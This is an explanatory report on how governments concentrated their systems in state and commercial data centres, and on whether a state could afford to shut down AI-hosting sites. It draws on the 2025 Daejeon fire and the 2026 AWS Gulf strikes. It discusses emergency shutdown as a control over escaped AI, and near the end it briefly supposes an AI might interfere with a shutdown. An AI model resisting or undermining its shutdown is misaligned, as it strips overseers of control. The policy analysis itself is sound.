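# Government systems in consolidated and commercial data centres, and what a state would lose by shutting down sites that host AI

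## How did governments come to run on so few data centres?

Governments keep tax, benefit, passport and police records on computers. A generation ago most agencies ran those computers themselves, often in their own offices. Since then many states have moved some of these systems into large data centres. Some of the centres belong to the state, and others to companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent computing power to any customer and also train and run advanced AI models.

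This overlap matters for policy because legislators in Britain and the United States have proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems, and one way to stop an AI system is to cut off the data centre that runs it. If a ministry's records sit in the same building, the cut takes them too. Would a state that cut off AI-hosting sites be disabling its own machinery, and would that prospect stop it from acting? The case for saying yes to both goes like this:

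1. Essential government systems sit in certain data centres.
2. Those same data centres host advanced AI.
3. A cut aimed at the AI could not spare the government systems.
4. The loss of those systems would be unbearable.
5. So the state would hold back.

This argument is a reconstruction, and nobody seems to have published all five steps together. The closest published work is Michael Vermeer's assessment for the RAND Corporation of how a government might fight an AI system that had escaped human control. Vermeer concluded that shutting down the internet would severely disrupt essential functions of society and probably would not fully work, because the network has so much redundancy. A data centre is a much smaller target than the internet, however. Vermeer's reasoning supports the general idea that a drastic shutdown harms the state that orders it, but does not settle whether government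 systems and AI actually share buildings.

The argument has two weaknesses, even before considering the evidence. First, steps 1 and 2 must be true of the same buildings. If a tax agency's records are in one Amazon building and the AI runs in another a thousand miles away, the state can shut down one without the other. Second, step 4 depends on what the shutdown would prevent. Governments might accept a loss to stop an AI system from attacking the power grid that they would never accept to stop a chatbot from giving bad advice.

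### The terms

A data centre is a building or campus that houses servers along with their power, cooling and network links. For example, the main one that the US Department of Homeland Security uses belongs to NASA and can draw on several power grids, with generators in reserve, according to the *FDCEA Compliance Report* (2025), a table of federal agencies' answers about their own sites under the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act. Consolidation means closing many small agency server rooms and moving their systems into a few large centres. A pensions agency, a passport office and a land registry, for instance, might each move their systems from servers in their own basements into one state-run building.

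The commercial cloud is computing rented from a company that serves many customers from its own data centres. Customers pay for what they use, so the pensions agency could rent twice as many machines in the week when annual statements go out and return them the week after. A cloud company groups its data centres into regions, each covering one area, and divides each region into availability zones, which it builds to fail independently. An agency that keeps copies of a system in two zones should be able to keep it running after a fire in either. But zones can still fail together. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *Datacenters Are America's National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones*, Iranian strikes in March 2026 took down two of the three zones in Amazon's region in the United Arab Emirates. A government region is a region, or a separate copy of the cloud, that the company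 reserves for government customers and sometimes for classified work. A defence ministry might pay extra for one so that its files never share a machine with a private company's.

The control plane is the software through which the cloud company starts, stops and manages customers' machines. When a technician at the pensions agency asks for a new server, the request goes there. If the control plane fails, running servers may keep working, but nobody can start new ones. Disaster recovery is a second copy of a system or its data, kept elsewhere and able to take over. A system can lack this copy for years without anyone noticing. When South Korea's national data centre in Daejeon caught fire in September 2025, only 28 of its 647 systems had a server copy elsewhere, according to figures from a governing-party legislator's office, reported in Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*.

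An AI-hosting site is a data centre where advanced AI models are trained or run, such as a cloud building with a hall full of AI chips. There are two ways to switch off the AI. A model shutdown stops one AI model, such as a chatbot, while the building and its other customers keep running. A pensions agency hosted there would be affected only if it used the chatbot. A site shutdown cuts off a whole building or region, so both the chatbot and the pensions stop. The five-step argument is about site shutdowns.

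### Consolidation into state-owned centres

South Korea consolidated early and thoroughly. Explaining the decision in an undated interview with OpenGov Asia, the head of the national centres said that ministries had competed to put services online in the early 2000s, which led to duplicate spending, a shortage of skilled staff and wide differences in how well each ministry ran its systems. The government built a data centre for its exclusive use and finished it in 2005. It moved in the systems of 22 agencies in 2006, opened a second centre at the end of 2007 and finished moving the systems of another 22 agencies by 2008.

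None of the 44 agencies welcomed the plan, because they wanted to keep their own systems, people and budgets. Those that ran national tax, police, foreign affairs and post-office finance refused, citing secrecy. The president and a task force that reported to him settled those disputes directly, and the post-office finance systems did move. Few countries have gone as far, perhaps partly because it took a head of state to get this done.

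By the time of the interview the centres ran more than 1,500 online services. Their head claimed they had saved 30% on operating costs and, after switching to cloud software built on open-source code, 60% on system purchases; both figures are the organisation's own. The centres were also promoted for their security, since one specialist team could defend every ministry at once. Its equipment automatically blocked 60,000 to 100,000 attacks a day. The South Korean government still describes the facility as a government-only data centre with its own cloud platform, shared by over 40 agencies.

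South Korea consolidated its government systems long before their backup site was ready. The interview included a promise of a dedicated backup centre by 2021, but the site, at Gongju, had still not opened when the Daejeon fire broke out in 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Disaster Recovery System Hindered by Budget Constraints... Gongju Center Opening Still Delayed* traces the first discussions of the site to 2008.

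The United States had a different problem, thousands of underused machine rooms. In 2009 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending and technology, found that agencies were using as little as 5% of the capacity of an estimated 150,000 servers. A 2007 estimate put the electricity cost of federal servers and data centres at about $450 million a year. Both figures appear in *Data Center Optimization* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. OMB launched a consolidation programme in 2010, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2014.

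GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2019) reported that agencies had closed 6,250 data centres by April of that year and saved $2.7 billion. Closures then slowed. GAO recorded 102 for fiscal year 2019 in *Data Center Optimization* (2020) and 96 for fiscal year 2020 in *Data Center Optimization* (2022). Agencies closed 58 more in 2021 and 20 in 2022 up to August. They reported $6.6 billion in savings for fiscal years 2012 to 2021, but that sum includes "cost avoidances", which are amounts an agency expects not to have to spend in future. GAO checked the reports for errors and gaps but did not independently validate the savings.

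The number of centres left is harder to establish, because OMB kept changing its definition of a data centre. The trade outlet DCD explains that the 2010 tally covered only facilities with 500 square feet of computer space. A later GAO review found 9,658 centres in May 2014, about 6,500 more than OMB had reported in 2011, even though agencies had been closing centres in the meantime.

| Date | Centres reported | What agencies counted |
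| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 2,094 | Facilities with 500 square feet of computer space |
| May 2014 | 9,658 | A wider definition that took in smaller rooms |
| 2018 | Over 5,900 | The last count before OMB narrowed the definition |
| October 2021 | 1,746 | Purpose-built, separate spaces only |

Most of the drop at the bottom of the table comes from a change in definition rather than closures. GAO found that agencies had removed approximately 4,500 centres from their inventories since May 2019 because OMB had redefined "data centre". An earlier GAO tally counted about 2,000 reclassified facilities, and the auditors warned that many of them would keep operating. Even under the narrower definition, a dedicated space with a single rack of servers and its own backup power can count as a data centre.

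The phrase "so few data centres" fits South Korea much better than the United States. Of the 1,746 American centres, the Department of Defense had 638, Veterans Affairs 274, Transportation 211 and State 141. Veterans Affairs still reported more than 258 in July 2025, with no central office managing them. In November 2026 GAO's *Federal Data Centers* found that 21 of the 24 largest agencies still had data centres of some kind, so no single shutdown could reach them all.

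Congress has meanwhile lost interest in closures for their own sake. It let the consolidation provisions lapse and in 2023 passed a replacement, the *Federal Data Center Enhancement Act*, which required OMB to set standards for security, resilience and availability. MeriTalk's *GAO Asks Congress to Revisit Federal Data Center Law* reported that, as of August 2026, only the Department of Justice and the Social Security Administration fully met the availability requirement. Many of the others could not show that they had a process for determining how long, and how often, their centres could be offline. An agency that has never determined this cannot say what it would lose in a shutdown. The law expired on 1 October 2026.

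### Renting from commercial clouds

In 2010, the year it began closing server rooms, OMB also started requiring agencies to move their IT services to the cloud when feasible, a policy that became known as "cloud first". A 2019 revision, Cloud Smart, put more weight on the skills and buying practices that agencies would need to choose well. Other governments also moved to the cloud, including Bahrain's, which went with Amazon. The US military and intelligence agencies signed large cloud contracts, known as JWCC and C2S respectively.

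The first reason for renting was cost. An agency that rents does not have to buy enough machines for its busiest day and leave them idle for the rest of the year, which was the waste that OMB had found in 2009. GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026) adds speed, since renting is quicker than building, but describes the cost as only "possibly" lower. Bills that vary with use are hard to forecast, and officials at 17 of the 24 agencies told GAO that controlling cloud costs had forced them to change how they manage IT.

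Renting also changes who does the work. If an agency rents bare infrastructure, the company runs the servers, storage and network, and the agency looks after the operating system and its own applications. If it rents finished software, such as email or billing, the company runs everything underneath. Either way, the agency needs fewer people to maintain hardware, but it still shares the security work with the company. OMB created the FedRAMP programme in 2011 to check cloud services against federal security requirements in a standard way, but GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) found that some of the agencies it reviewed had not documented how they would respond to or recover from a security incident in the cloud.

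Reliability also favours consolidation, at least for small agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told OMB in 2025 that it was moving mission-critical systems into "co-location" sites, commercial buildings where a customer installs its own equipment, because those sites are more reliable. Homeland Security also uses such sites, some run by Equinix. Running a system with two cloud companies that can stand in for each other gives better protection against a large failure, but GAO notes that this requires staff who know both, and they are scarce. Agencies often have contracts with several companies but haven't connected the systems, so one provider could not take over if another went down.

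According to GAO, federal spending on cloud contracts grew over ten years from $2.3 billion to more than $10 billion a year. That is roughly a fourteenth of the $140 billion or so that the President's budget planned for IT in fiscal year 2025. The share is uncertain because GAO also judged the procurement records too imprecise for adding up cloud spending, though they are good evidence that it has grown. The records also don't show where the systems run. A contract for email software, for example, doesn't specify which building holds the email or whether that building also hosts an AI model.

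Consolidation and renting therefore affect the five-step argument differently. A state that consolidates into its own centres becomes vulnerable to losing one building, but a shutdown aimed at a company's AI would not affect that building unless advanced AI also ran there. Renting, by contrast, can put a ministry's systems and an AI model in the same building. The distinction is becoming less clear, though. Asia Business Daily's *Government Begins Full-Scale Operation of Integrated Information System Management* reported that after the Daejeon fire South Korea restored 14 of the damaged systems in a cloud that it runs with private partners inside its own centre at Daegu.

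### What never moved

Some of the most important systems took neither route. The best-known American case is the Individual Master File, where the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps every individual taxpayer's account. GAO's *Information Technology* calls it the authoritative source for that data and gives its age as 60 years. A GAO official interviewed in WXXI News' *Old government tech poses cybersecurity risks, warns GAO official* (2026) dated it to 1970 and said it was still in use in November 2026. It is written in assembly language and COBOL, which fewer and fewer people can maintain.

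The IRS has kept its 1960s-era tax system partly because managers struggle to win budget for replacing something that works. The agency at one point suspended two projects essential to the replacement and moved the staff to other priorities, which left the completion date, previously 2030, unknown. Timing is also a problem. A former IRS commissioner, quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *IRS is making headway on modernizing 1960s-era tax system, commissioner says* (2024), compared the job to fixing a plane in flight, because tax season comes every year and Congress keeps changing the tax code. The law also plays a part, as the Treasury told OMB that special legal rules govern where and how the IRS may keep the taxpayer information in its data centres.

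The replacement is progressing again. The IRS has converted the old code to Java, and Government Executive (2026) reports that a new processing engine went into production in 2025, with more work to do. A system can be rewritten in a newer programming language and still run in the same building.

A shutdown of commercial AI sites would thus probably leave the master file running, but it is less clear whether the tax service would still work. The file connects to hundreds of other IRS applications, and more than 60,000 employees work on taxpayers' accounts every day through a system that draws on it and posts changes back, according to the Treasury Department's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. The IRS also has cloud projects. If some of the applications around the file run in a company's data centre, a shutdown could leave the accounts intact but prevent staff from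 using them.

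## What did South Korea lose when one government data centre burned in 2025?

In September 2025 a fire stopped every system in the Daejeon headquarters of South Korea's National Information Resources Service (NIRS), the agency that runs the country's consolidated centres. That building held more than a third of the roughly 1,600 systems NIRS hosts, according to *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025). South Korea had to bear the loss for three months, although the five-step argument holds that a state could not bear such a loss.

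The fire started while NIRS was trying to make the building safer. After a data centre at Pangyo, near Seoul, burned in 2022, NIRS concluded that lithium batteries were a fire risk in computer rooms. It decided to move its own batteries to a basement level, according to Financial News' *BAI* (2026). They were part of the uninterruptible power supply, which keeps servers running through a power cut until the generators start.

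At about 8.20 pm on Friday 26 September, shortly before the Chuseok holiday, 13 workers were working on the batteries in a fifth-floor server room when one battery sparked and caught fire. About 100 people got out of the building and one worker suffered minor burns, according to The Korea Times' *Citizens brace for prolonged disruptions after blaze knocks out gov't data center*. NIRS staff asked the firefighters to limit their use of water, fearing it would damage the computer network. The batteries went into thermal runaway, in which each cell's heat sets off the next. Firefighters began spraying water only at 11.13 pm, nearly three hours after the fire started, according to *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공* (김, 2026), a Korean-language account of the later state audit. They contained the flames after 10 hours and put the fire out at 6 pm on 27 September, about 22 hours after it began.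 By then it had destroyed 384 batteries and everything in Room 7-1, where it started.

### Most of the outage began as a shutdown

Room 7-1 held 96 of the 647 systems that the government first listed for the building. Staff switched off the other 551, or 85% of the total, to keep the fire from reaching them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. Lee gives heat damage as the reason. Either way, the fire had not touched most of the systems that South Koreans lost that weekend.

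Many of those systems were some distance from the fire. The building has nine computer rooms on four floors. The fifth floor held 330 systems, with 200 in Room 7, 96 in Room 7-1 and 34 in Room 8. The remaining 317 ran on lower floors.

The people in charge of South Korea's central government computers switched off hundreds of working systems when they thought the danger was serious enough, which counts against the idea that a state would always hold back. But they had reasons to expect a short outage. On the Sunday officials were still talking of about two weeks, and it isn't clear they would have done the same if they had known how long the restart would take.

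The same night also offers some support for the argument, because officials put protecting their systems ahead of dealing with the danger when they asked firefighters to hold back on water. State auditors later criticised the request. They also found that staff had not cut power to the computer room before the firefighters arrived, although the emergency manual required it. Officials may have found it easier to accept a loss they could reverse, since a switched-off server will normally start again but a soaked one may not.

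The figure of 647 was too low. By 15 October the official total was 709, according to The Asia Business Daily's *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire*, which does not comment on the increase. The number of systems in the highest importance grade had risen from 36 to 40. The fire had been out for more than two weeks, so the extra 62 systems had probably been down since the first night but left off the official list. If so, the agency responsible for the building spent the first days of the crisis without a complete inventory of what was in it.

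### How fast the systems came back

Before NIRS could restart the 551 undamaged systems, it had to restore the network, security devices and cooling they all depended on. By the morning of 28 September, more than half of the network equipment and 763 of the 767 core security devices were running again, and the cooling was back. The ministry then planned to restart the systems in sequence. On 29 September it reported 73 systems working. It expected the undamaged ones to return within one or two weeks and the 96 destroyed ones to take up to a month, since it would have to rebuild them on a cloud platform at its Daegu centre.

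Both forecasts were too optimistic. By 8 October only 167 of the 647 systems were back, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered* (2025). Even if all 167 were among the 551 undamaged systems that staff had switched off, 384 of those were still off after 12 days.

The interior minister, Yun Ho-jung, gave some of the reasons when he visited the site that day. Workers had just finished cleaning dust out of Room 8, which still had no power supply. Many systems in Rooms 7 and 7-1 also worked with others in Rooms 5 and 6, one floor below. A benefits website, for example, might run on an intact server on the fourth floor but check each applicant's identity against a database on the fifth, so it would be of little use until both were running.

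Reports of the daily counts sorted systems by importance, not by whether they had burned, so they can't show how quickly each group recovered. However, 145 systems were still down on 28 October and only 96 had burned, so the fire had not destroyed at least 49 of those still down. The burned systems probably came back last. The government had aimed to finish restoring them by about 20 November. The final three systems to return, on 29 December, had all moved to the Daegu cloud, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. The move suggests that they came from the burned room, and if they did, the government missed its target by more than five weeks.

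The ministry grades each system from 1, the most important, to 4, by how many people depend on it and how much its service matters. The Asia Business Daily's *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%... 'Munseo24' Service Resumes* lists 40 systems in Grade 1, 68 in Grade 2, 261 in Grade 3 and 340 in Grade 4. The table shows the share of systems in each grade that were running on the dates for which the government released figures.

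| Date | Days after the fire | All systems restored | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 September | 3 | 73 of 647 (11.3%) | 55.6% | – | – | – |
| 8 October | 12 | 167 of 647 (25.8%) | 22 systems | – | – | – |
| 15 October | 19 | 309 of 709 (43.6%) | 77.5% | 54.4% | 47.1% | 34.7% |
| 18 October | 22 | 367 of 709 (51.8%) | 77.5% | 64.7% | 57.1% | 42.1% |
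| 24 October | 28 | 481 of 709 (67.8%) | 85.0% | 76.5% | 70.1% | 62.4% |
| 28 October | 32 | 564 of 709 (79.5%) | 92.5% | 80.9% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| 30 December | 95 | 709 of 709 (100%) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The government restored about 20 systems a day in the ten days up to 28 October. It took another 63 days to restore the last 145, or a little over two a day. The figures for 28 October come from The Asia Business Daily's *79.5% of National Information Systems Restored* (2025).

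The percentages somewhat overstate the recovery, because the government counted a system as restored when its main functions worked. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Computer System Recovery Rate at 51.8%*, some systems in the 18 October count still lacked search, internal messaging or older accounting records. Munseo24, which citizens use to exchange official documents with public bodies, came back on 24 October but could not yet send files larger than 20 megabytes.

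Grade 1 systems came back fastest. But state auditors found that 12 of the 58 systems with the highest recovery priority took more than three weeks to restore, and 10 of those took more than four. These 58 are apparently a different list from the 40 systems in Grade 1. The 2025 manual set no target recovery times, so staff concentrated first on the computer rooms with the worst damage, regardless of which systems were in them.

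### Why there was so little to fall back on

Very few of the 647 Daejeon systems had a disaster recovery copy. Asia Business Daily distinguishes server recovery, in which a second machine elsewhere takes over at once when the first one fails, from storage recovery, in which only the data is kept elsewhere and someone must set up a machine to use it. Of the 647 systems, 28 had server recovery and another 19 had storage recovery. None of the 96 systems in the burned room had server recovery.

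The auditors' later figures are slightly higher. They found that 54 of the 709 systems (7.6%) had some form of disaster recovery, but only seven used it after the fire, according to 김's report for the news agency Newspim, *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*.

Ordinary backups, which are copies of data not meant to run a service, were more common. NIRS said it copied more than 60% of its major systems' data online every day and offline at the end of each month. However, only 352 systems had a remote backup, according to Asia Business Daily. According to Newspim's report on the audit, 237 of 690 backup facilities were in the same computer room as the systems they protected. Herald Business gave the figure as 237 of 709 systems. Either way, that is about a third, and for some systems the fire destroyed both the data and its backup.

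The worst permanent loss was G-Drive, an online file store where about 191,000 officials at 74 agencies saved their work documents. Jennings-Trace (2025), in *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*, put the loss at more than 850 terabytes, or about 4.5 gigabytes per official. NIRS had left G-Drive out of its backups because the files were bulky and unstructured (loose documents rather than database records). G-Drive's storage was also large but slow, which made an outside copy impossible, according to Asia Business Daily. It is hard to see why a government could not have bought faster storage or made a slow copy. NIRS also left a large National Fire Agency data collection out of its backups, and that was permanently lost too.

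The dedicated backup centre at Gongju could have reduced the damage. Builders finished it in May 2023, but it had almost no computer equipment for two more years. Lee reports that the government did not spend the 25.1 billion won set aside for equipment in 2024 and budgeted only 1.6 billion won for 2025. Engineers finished installing the systems at the end of September 2025, around the time of the Daejeon fire, and full operations began in October. For 2026, the National Assembly approved 343.4 billion won for recovery systems and a gradual move out of Daejeon.

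A long outage of the administrative network in November 2023 had already led to calls for duplicate systems that could take over immediately. In an audit finished in August 2025, state auditors found that equipment failures at NIRS rose sharply after four to seven years of use, but the agency was keeping equipment for six to nine years.

### What people could not do, and what they did instead

Of the first 647 systems on the list, 436 served the public and 211 were internal. The best-known was Government24, the portal where South Koreans get official documents. One user had to postpone a moving contract that required a copy of the resident registration, and another worried about missing a Monday deadline. Online postal services stopped working, as did the mobile identification cards that many people carry instead of plastic ones. Bereaved families had trouble booking cremations because the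 reservation system was down. Companies complained that they could not use the state's electronic procurement system or its system for managing trade in strategic goods.

Banks ran their own computers but still had problems because they rely on the government to verify customers' identities. They reported failures in opening accounts by phone, issuing digital certificates and registering passwords. The Korea Housing Finance Corporation, which backs mortgages and pensions, warned customers to expect delays. Financial regulators called an emergency meeting on the Saturday and told banks to explain alternatives to their customers.

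The most worrying item on Lee's list of services that went offline is the 119 emergency call system. It is unclear how much the fire disrupted emergency calls, and most of the complaints that newspapers reported were about documents, payments and deliveries.

Officials lost their email along with their files, and used private messaging apps until email returned. At the government complex in Seoul, staff could not get in with their mobile passes, according to a notice on the entrance. When Munseo24 came back without its notification service, the government sent the notices through KakaoTalk, a commercial messaging app. The system that reminds citizens about expiring passports, police fines and car inspections held some of its messages until late October and then sent them in batches. President Lee Jae Myung told ministries to restore passports and welfare support first, and to arrange alternatives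 for services that would take longer.

NIRS first estimated the damage from the fire at 59.7 billion won, about $44 million, counting clean-up costs and the market value of buildings and equipment. At replacement cost, the figure was 107 billion won. The auditors then commissioned the Korean Association for Public Administration to include the wider harm, which brought the total to 351.1 billion won, or roughly $260 million. Of that, 249.4 billion won was for lost work data, officials' lost productivity and citizens' wasted time. The total must involve a good deal of guesswork, since nobody knows what the lost data was worth. It comes to less than 7,000 won, or about $5, for each of the country's 52 million or so people. This was a serious failure of administration, but a state could survive a much larger loss.

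### Disease reporting without the reporting system

The average cost per person could still hide a service whose failure might kill people, and infectious disease reporting is an obvious candidate. The Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency (KDCA) collects reports from hospitals, clinics and laboratories through a single national system. Doctors' reports normally go to one of about 261 public health centres, then to the local government and the KDCA, while laboratories send their results electronically. The fire stopped this automated reporting for a little over a month, until 28 October.

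South Korea sorts its reportable diseases into four classes, and the KDCA found a separate substitute for each level of urgency.

Class 1 covers the most dangerous diseases, such as viral haemorrhagic fevers, Middle East respiratory syndrome and avian influenza. Doctors must report them immediately. Within hours, the KDCA turned its 1339 telephone hotline from a public information service into the channel for these reports.

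Doctors have 24 hours to report class 2 and 3 diseases, which include measles, chickenpox and hepatitis, and there are too many cases to handle by phone and fax alone. Within a day the KDCA built an online form with Naver Forms, a tool from a South Korean internet company. Doctors phoned or faxed their cases to the local health centre, where staff typed the main details into the form on a computer or phone. The KDCA's analysts checked the entries, and its regional offices phoned the health centres when something looked wrong.

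For Class 4 diseases, which include influenza, the KDCA relies on weekly figures from selected hospitals and clinics. It sent them a standard spreadsheet and had them upload it through Google Forms, which it chose because they could attach the file directly. The weekly reports came out throughout the outage.

When the main system returned, the KDCA asked health centres to enter the official notifications from the outage by 18 November. It then compared the temporary forms with the restored system for 21 diseases in Classes 2 and 3. The forms had recorded 3,913 cases and the system held 4,098, a shortfall of 185 cases, or about 4.5%. Chickenpox and hepatitis C accounted for 160 of the missing cases. The KDCA thinks laboratories probably confirmed many of them only after the system was back.

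The agency also reported a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets, but this shows only that diseases with many cases in one set also tended to have many in the other. If the forms had missed exactly half the cases of every disease, the correlation would still have been 1. The 4.5% shortfall is better evidence that the fallback worked, although the KDCA compared only national totals for the whole period, which would not reveal a cluster that staff recorded a week late or in the wrong district.

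Under the fallback, many cases had to be entered twice, once during the outage and once after it. The KDCA did not quantify the extra hours or formally measure response times. The forms asked for an age range, the date, the number of cases and how certain the diagnosis was. They left out names, identification numbers and dates of birth to protect privacy, so the KDCA could count cases but could not tell from the forms who the patients were.

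It also helped that there were only 4,098 cases, or about 16 per health centre over the whole outage, which is one every two days. Staff can type that many by hand, but they could not handle every welfare application or passport renewal in the country that way.

The KDCA kept going by using Naver and Google, and other officials used commercial messaging apps. The fire was in a state building, so it didn't affect these companies' services. This makes the episode less reassuring about a shutdown of sites that host commercial AI, which could stop services like these. A government planning such a shutdown would need a fallback that didn't depend on the same companies, which could mean telephones, fax machines and paper for the first few days.

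### Causes, audit and prosecutions

The Board of Audit and Inspection (BAI), South Korea's state auditor, published its findings on 7 September 2026. NIRS had signed a contract worth 3.04 billion won with two companies to move the batteries. South Korean law in principle bars contractors from subcontracting electrical work, but one of the two companies handed its whole share to the other, which passed its own share to a third company. The third company gave the dismantling and reinstallation of the battery racks to two more firms, neither of which was registered for electrical work.

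NIRS could have noticed problems with the contractors before the fire. One of the original contractors sent nobody to any of the ten progress meetings between July and September 2025. In August the site manager told NIRS that he was bringing in outside workers, but NIRS did not check who they worked for or whether their firms were registered. The workers began the job without help from the battery manufacturer, switched off only one of the eight breakers on the battery racks, and did not insulate the ends of the cables properly. The BAI presumes that a spark between the fourth and fifth racks started the fire.

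NIRS had also refused to let firefighters inspect its computer rooms, including the one that later burned, because the rooms were a security zone. An inspection might have revealed the danger. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) dates the decision to inspect to five months before the fire. Korean-language reports put the refusal in 2024, more than a year before the fire, and they are probably right, since one specifies May. NIRS wrote a manual for battery fires in October 2024 but never distributed it, so the only copy was on one official's computer. Fire drills lasted about ten minutes and did not cover batteries.

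The BAI listed 18 violations and asked for disciplinary action against four people, including the suspension of a team leader. It also told NIRS to prepare penalties and compensation claims against the contractors.

The criminal cases have moved more slowly. Police booked four people, including workers and a site supervisor, within five days of the fire (Jeong, 2025, *Police book four individuals over Daejeon data center fire*). They raided the NIRS offices the next day (Lee, 2025, *Police raid NIRS offices over South Korea data centre fire*). In December 2025 they referred 19 people, including former NIRS director Lee Jae-yong, and four companies to prosecutors on charges of causing a fire through professional negligence or breaking the electrical construction law. Prosecutors sent the case back for more investigation and later took it over. Some time after March 2026 they were still considering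 whether to indict anyone (Herald Business, *Lee Jae-yong faces reinvestigation on obstruction of duties charges*).

A civic group had separately accused the president, the prime minister, the interior minister and the former director of neglecting their duties. Police dropped that case in March 2026, and prosecutors asked them to reinvestigate whether anyone had obstructed official business. Herald Business reports that the request concerned only the former director, while Segye Ilbo's *검찰, 국정자원 화재로 피고발 李 대통령·金 총리 등 재수사 요청* reports that it also covered the president and ministers.

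### How far the case carries

The state owned the Daejeon centre, so NIRS could decide on its own which systems to switch off and when to restart them. In a commercial cloud, the government would have to work through the provider, whose other customers would also want their systems back. But the provider might well be better at restarting them, because unlike NIRS it would probably not keep its emergency manual on a single computer.

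No AI was involved either. Nobody at Daejeon had to weigh the loss of tax or postal services against the danger from an AI system, or worry that the system might interfere with the shutdown. Everyone agreed that the fire had to be put out. There would probably be more doubt about whether an AI was dangerous, and that doubt might make officials hesitate to cut it off even if they expected smaller losses.

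Finally, a shutdown order would not by itself melt batteries, fill server rooms with dust or destroy 850 terabytes of files, as the fire did, so a government could reasonably hope to restore its systems in less than 95 days. It is hard to say how much less, since the undamaged systems at Daejeon were slow to return partly because they were connected to burned ones. Even without a fire, such connections would cause trouble if the state shut down one site and left the others running.

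## How have other governments coped when cloud sites or internal networks failed?

South Korea's officials could enter their damaged building and decide which systems to restart. Bahrain's government had already moved most of its computing to the cloud when Iranian strikes damaged an Amazon data centre there in March 2026, so it had to wait for Amazon, as other customers did. No other state seems to have come closer to losing a commercial cloud site outright, though there is little public information about how Bahrain managed.

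In October 2025, a software fault at Amazon's site in Virginia disrupted the British tax authority's online services. In November 2026, the US National Security Agency had three days of trouble with its internal network. In 2023, a ransomware attack cut off a county in Oregon from its police and jail records.

### Drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf regions

Three of the 39 regions run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, are in the Middle East, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Israel, according to Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*. On 1 March 2026, after US and Israeli attacks on Iran, drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another strike nearby damaged one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings' structure and cut their power, and in some places the water used to put out the fires did further damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it chose the Bahrain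 site because AWS ran US military work there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

AWS was far too optimistic in its early messages to customers. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's status log for Bahrain, begins at 05:56 UTC on 2 March with errors in one zone. Engineers blamed a "localized power issue" and at first expected repairs to take many hours, then at least a day. AWS first mentioned drones at 00:22 UTC on 3 March, more than 18 hours after the first entry. In the same message, it warned of a long recovery and advised customers to copy their data and consider leaving the Middle East regions.

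AWS's UAE region has three availability zones, and the strikes badly impaired two of them. AWS designs a region to survive the loss of one. If three zones share the work equally and have just enough spare machines to cover the loss of any one, each can carry half of the region's load. If two fail, the remaining zone can run only half of the work.

Stored data has a similar problem because cloud databases often keep three copies in three zones and accept a change only when two copies confirm it. With two zones down, the last copy may be intact but unable to accept changes. AWS also reported that some services in the surviving UAE zone were failing because they depended on the damaged zones, much as undamaged servers in Daejeon had to wait for databases on the burned floor.

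The distance between zones did not protect them either. AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can pass between them quickly. That separation protects against most fires and floods, but not against a military with drones. An order to shut down a whole region would take every zone at once, so an agency with copies in two zones would lose both.

The strikes also impaired the control plane, and customers had trouble reaching the console they needed to move their systems elsewhere. AWS said it was prioritising the tools for copying and moving data.

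The early reports mostly named companies as victims. The ride and delivery platform Careem and several large banks, including Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, reported disruption. Chan, writing two days after the first strikes, described the disruption as localised and limited. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence research institute, called it significant for finance, business and consumer services in the UAE and the wider region. Both can be right, since few people outside the region noticed the disruption, while a bank customer in Abu Dhabi might well have.

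Bahrain's region suffered a second disruption on the night of Monday 23 March, which Amazon attributed to "the ongoing conflict". The National's *Live updates* (2026) linked it to drone activity. The table shows what happened in the two regions after that.

| 2026 | UAE region | Bahrain region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–3 March | Two of three zones badly impaired | One zone without power |
| 23–24 March | – | Second disruption, with trouble in another zone |
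| April | – | Whole region unavailable |
| 21 July | – | Iran claims to have targeted AWS there again |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in one zone and keeps working on the other two | AWS gives up on all data that customers had not moved out |

It is unclear when Bahrain lost its second zone. The networking company Alkira, an AWS customer, recorded trouble there on 24 March in *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). AWS later dated the failure to April, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). The zone may have been only partly working from late March and failed completely some days later. The exact date matters because it was customers' last chance to copy their data. After the region went down, the database company MongoDB told customers that their Bahrain systems were not running and that customers could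 not change, move, back up or restore them. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* also relayed AWS's 30 April estimate that recovery would take several months.

By September AWS had stopped promising recovery for Bahrain, saying it had exhausted every option for restoring what customers had left there and that the damage went beyond what its multi-zone services could withstand. Markovic (2026) called the loss permanent in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*. AWS promised its next update for early 2027.

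The UAE region was partly recoverable, but AWS's September list of affected zones included one it had described as working normally on 3 March, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. AWS was replacing equipment there and gave no date for a full return.

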